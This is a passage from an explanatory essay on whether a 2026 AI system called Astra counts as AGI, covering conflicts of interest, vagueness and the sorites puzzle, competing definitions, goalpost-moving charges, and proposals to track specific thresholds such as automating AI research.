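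Money can still influence who uses the term "AGI". The Next Web reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and held $99 billion in shares of its own customers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a financial interest makes someone's criterion less suitable as a public standard, even though it does not make the criterion false. The same reasoning applies to critics whose reputations depend on AGI being far away.

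On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2% while CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to be a good test, and that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be better. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about one point to real rates, so a forecast of 10% growth would imply rates near 10%. Real rates have not risen to anything like that level. But they only test whether investors expect explosive economic growth. A system could match people at most mental tasks and still spread slowly through the economy, and investors who had expected Astra would have had no reason to react to its release.

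### Clear cases without an exact line

Some of the disagreement would remain even if nobody had anything to gain, because "AGI" is a vague word. It has clear cases on both sides but no exact boundary. A pocket calculator is not AGI, while a machine that could learn and do everything any person can would be. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the transition to driving into the San Francisco Bay Area, where no particular metre of road marks the entrance but a driver who has reached Oakland is certainly there.

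Vagueness creates a puzzle that philosophers call the sorites, from the Greek for "heap". One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. Repeating that step would "prove" that a million grains are not a heap. Similarly, one more correct answer on a test never seems to turn a system into AGI, but it does not follow that no system could qualify.

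One response, supervaluationism, holds that a statement is true if it is true for every reasonable place to draw the line, false if it is false for all of them, and otherwise neither true nor false. So "a calculator is AGI" is false, while "Astra is AGI" may be neither. Brockman's suggestion that the threshold might lie at the previous model, Astra or the next one fits this view, but Huang's flat statement fits only if Astra is already well past the disputed range.

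The choice of required success rate shows how wide that stretch can be. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. If those figures come from the logistic curve that METR uses, then $k\approx0.6$, and the horizon at 90% is about 18 minutes. These figures all describe the same system, and no fact about intelligence determines which success rate a human-level worker must have.

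虎嗅网 also argues that the controversy proves AGI has not arrived, because reaching it would end the dispute. Disagreement among informed people is some evidence that Astra is not a clear case of AGI, but it could be a borderline case rather than a clear failure. Some people would also keep objecting however capable the machines became, as Feser does on philosophical grounds. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom 吴 cites, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find a turning point even in retrospect.

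### Several definitions, several verdicts

An exact line would not help people who are measuring different things. If two drivers' maps put the Bay Area in different places, one driver may be in the middle of it while the other is nowhere near. The definitions already discussed give the following results for Astra.

| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | 41.4% on AutomationBench; 65% of the requirements in Epoch's October tests | Not met on this evidence |
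| Acquires any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, in one kind of game | Not established |
| Has all the cognitive faculties of a human (Burnell and colleagues) | In March 2026 researchers still lacked many of the tests | Unknown |
| Learns, collaborates and builds tools (Forrester) | Wrote its own programs; learned within a session | Barely met |
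| Has an open-ended range of abilities through language (Agüera y Arcas) | Earlier language models already had one | Met years ago |

A person could accept every entry in the middle column and still have no single answer to whether Astra is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports a similar outcome for the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper found that the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on a wider range of abilities or on learning, and there was too little evidence about whether AI was replacing labour to judge it under the economic definition. One researcher did all the scoring, so others might score some cases differently.

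The paper also argues that better evidence alone is unlikely to produce agreement, because "intelligence" is partly a term of praise. Choosing a definition therefore involves deciding which achievements deserve that praise. Rebecca Johnson similarly objects that the Charter puts economic productivity ahead of care, responsibility and ethical judgement. New tests of whether Astra does useful work cannot settle whether that is the right standard.

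### Moving the goalposts

A separate complaint is that critics change the standard after a machine meets it. Musser describes how researchers redrew the boundary between human and machine after programs learned to play chess and Go, and again when chatbots appeared. Forrester accuses Marcus of doing this with AGI, saying that Marcus helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult and then "shifted the debate" to ten much harder tasks.

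Marcus and Brundage published their tasks in December 2024, before the 2025 definition that Forrester mentions, so Marcus did not invent them in response to Astra. He can fairly be criticised for using them against Huang as though AGI required them, because the bet treats them only as strong evidence of AGI. Not all of the later changes to the list made it harder. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task of converting proofs, the rules limited it to papers that rely mainly on results already available in computer-checkable form.

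Companies can also lower the standard for AGI or stop stating one, and anyone who objects when critics raise it should object to this too. By September, Huang was no longer using his earlier criterion of a billion-dollar company. Brockman called AGI a spiritual concept, although OpenAI's Charter defines it by performance at economically valuable work.

The best reply to the charge is that a passed test may have been a poor one. Before Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it was reasonable to think that playing at that level required broad intelligence. Deep Blue did it mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could do little else. People who then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence had learned that chess didn't require it. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* compares a bad test of intelligence to measuring happiness by how often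 someone smiles. If an unhappy actor passed, it would make sense to replace the test.

This reply is convincing only if the critic can identify the flaw. With chess, the flaw is that a narrow program can win. ARC Prize gave the same warning when it launched its test, so its caution about Astra was not a change of mind. A critic who accepted a test until a machine passed it, and whose only reason for rejecting it is that a machine passed, has changed the standard after the fact. A public bet makes this harder because it fixes the tasks, the deadline and the required number of successes in advance.

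Anyone who called Astra AGI in September because it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would, to be consistent, have to say much the same of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, which came close to that score in November.

### Naming the threshold instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AGI is not a useful milestone, because no single level of capability would suddenly affect society. New technology also takes time to spread through workplaces and institutions. Their view fits the aftermath of Astra's launch better than the phrase "AGI era" does. Anyone who accepts it can ask about particular abilities and effects instead of whether a system is AGI.

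In forecasts about ordinary work, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave AI a 10% chance of being able to transfer a finished article to Epoch's website and newsletter by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. The task counts as complete only if Ho would want to use the result. Deciding that still requires judgement, but it is much easier than deciding whether AI has become generally intelligent.

Forecasters interested in larger consequences often ask when AI will automate AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its authors thought AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The threshold matters because AI that improves AI could speed up everything that follows, even if it could not run a shop or follow the plot of a film. Writing about Astra's launch, Siegler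 similarly argues that AI's growing role in training new models is more important than any declaration of AGI.

Specific thresholds also have drawbacks. "Replace the best researchers" has borderline cases, such as an AI that runs all the experiments while people still choose the questions. Developers can also tune a model to a named task, as they do to benchmarks. The $100 billion clause shows that a threshold can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. The word "AGI" at least directs attention to breadth, which a list of separate achievements may not show if a different system is responsible for each one.

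For most practical purposes, a specific threshold is still the better choice, provided it follows from the decision people have to make. An employer needs to know how often a system's work is good enough to use without correction. A government worried about rapid self-improvement needs to know how much of a laboratory's research can be done by AI alone. Neither has to wait for agreement on whether Astra was AGI.
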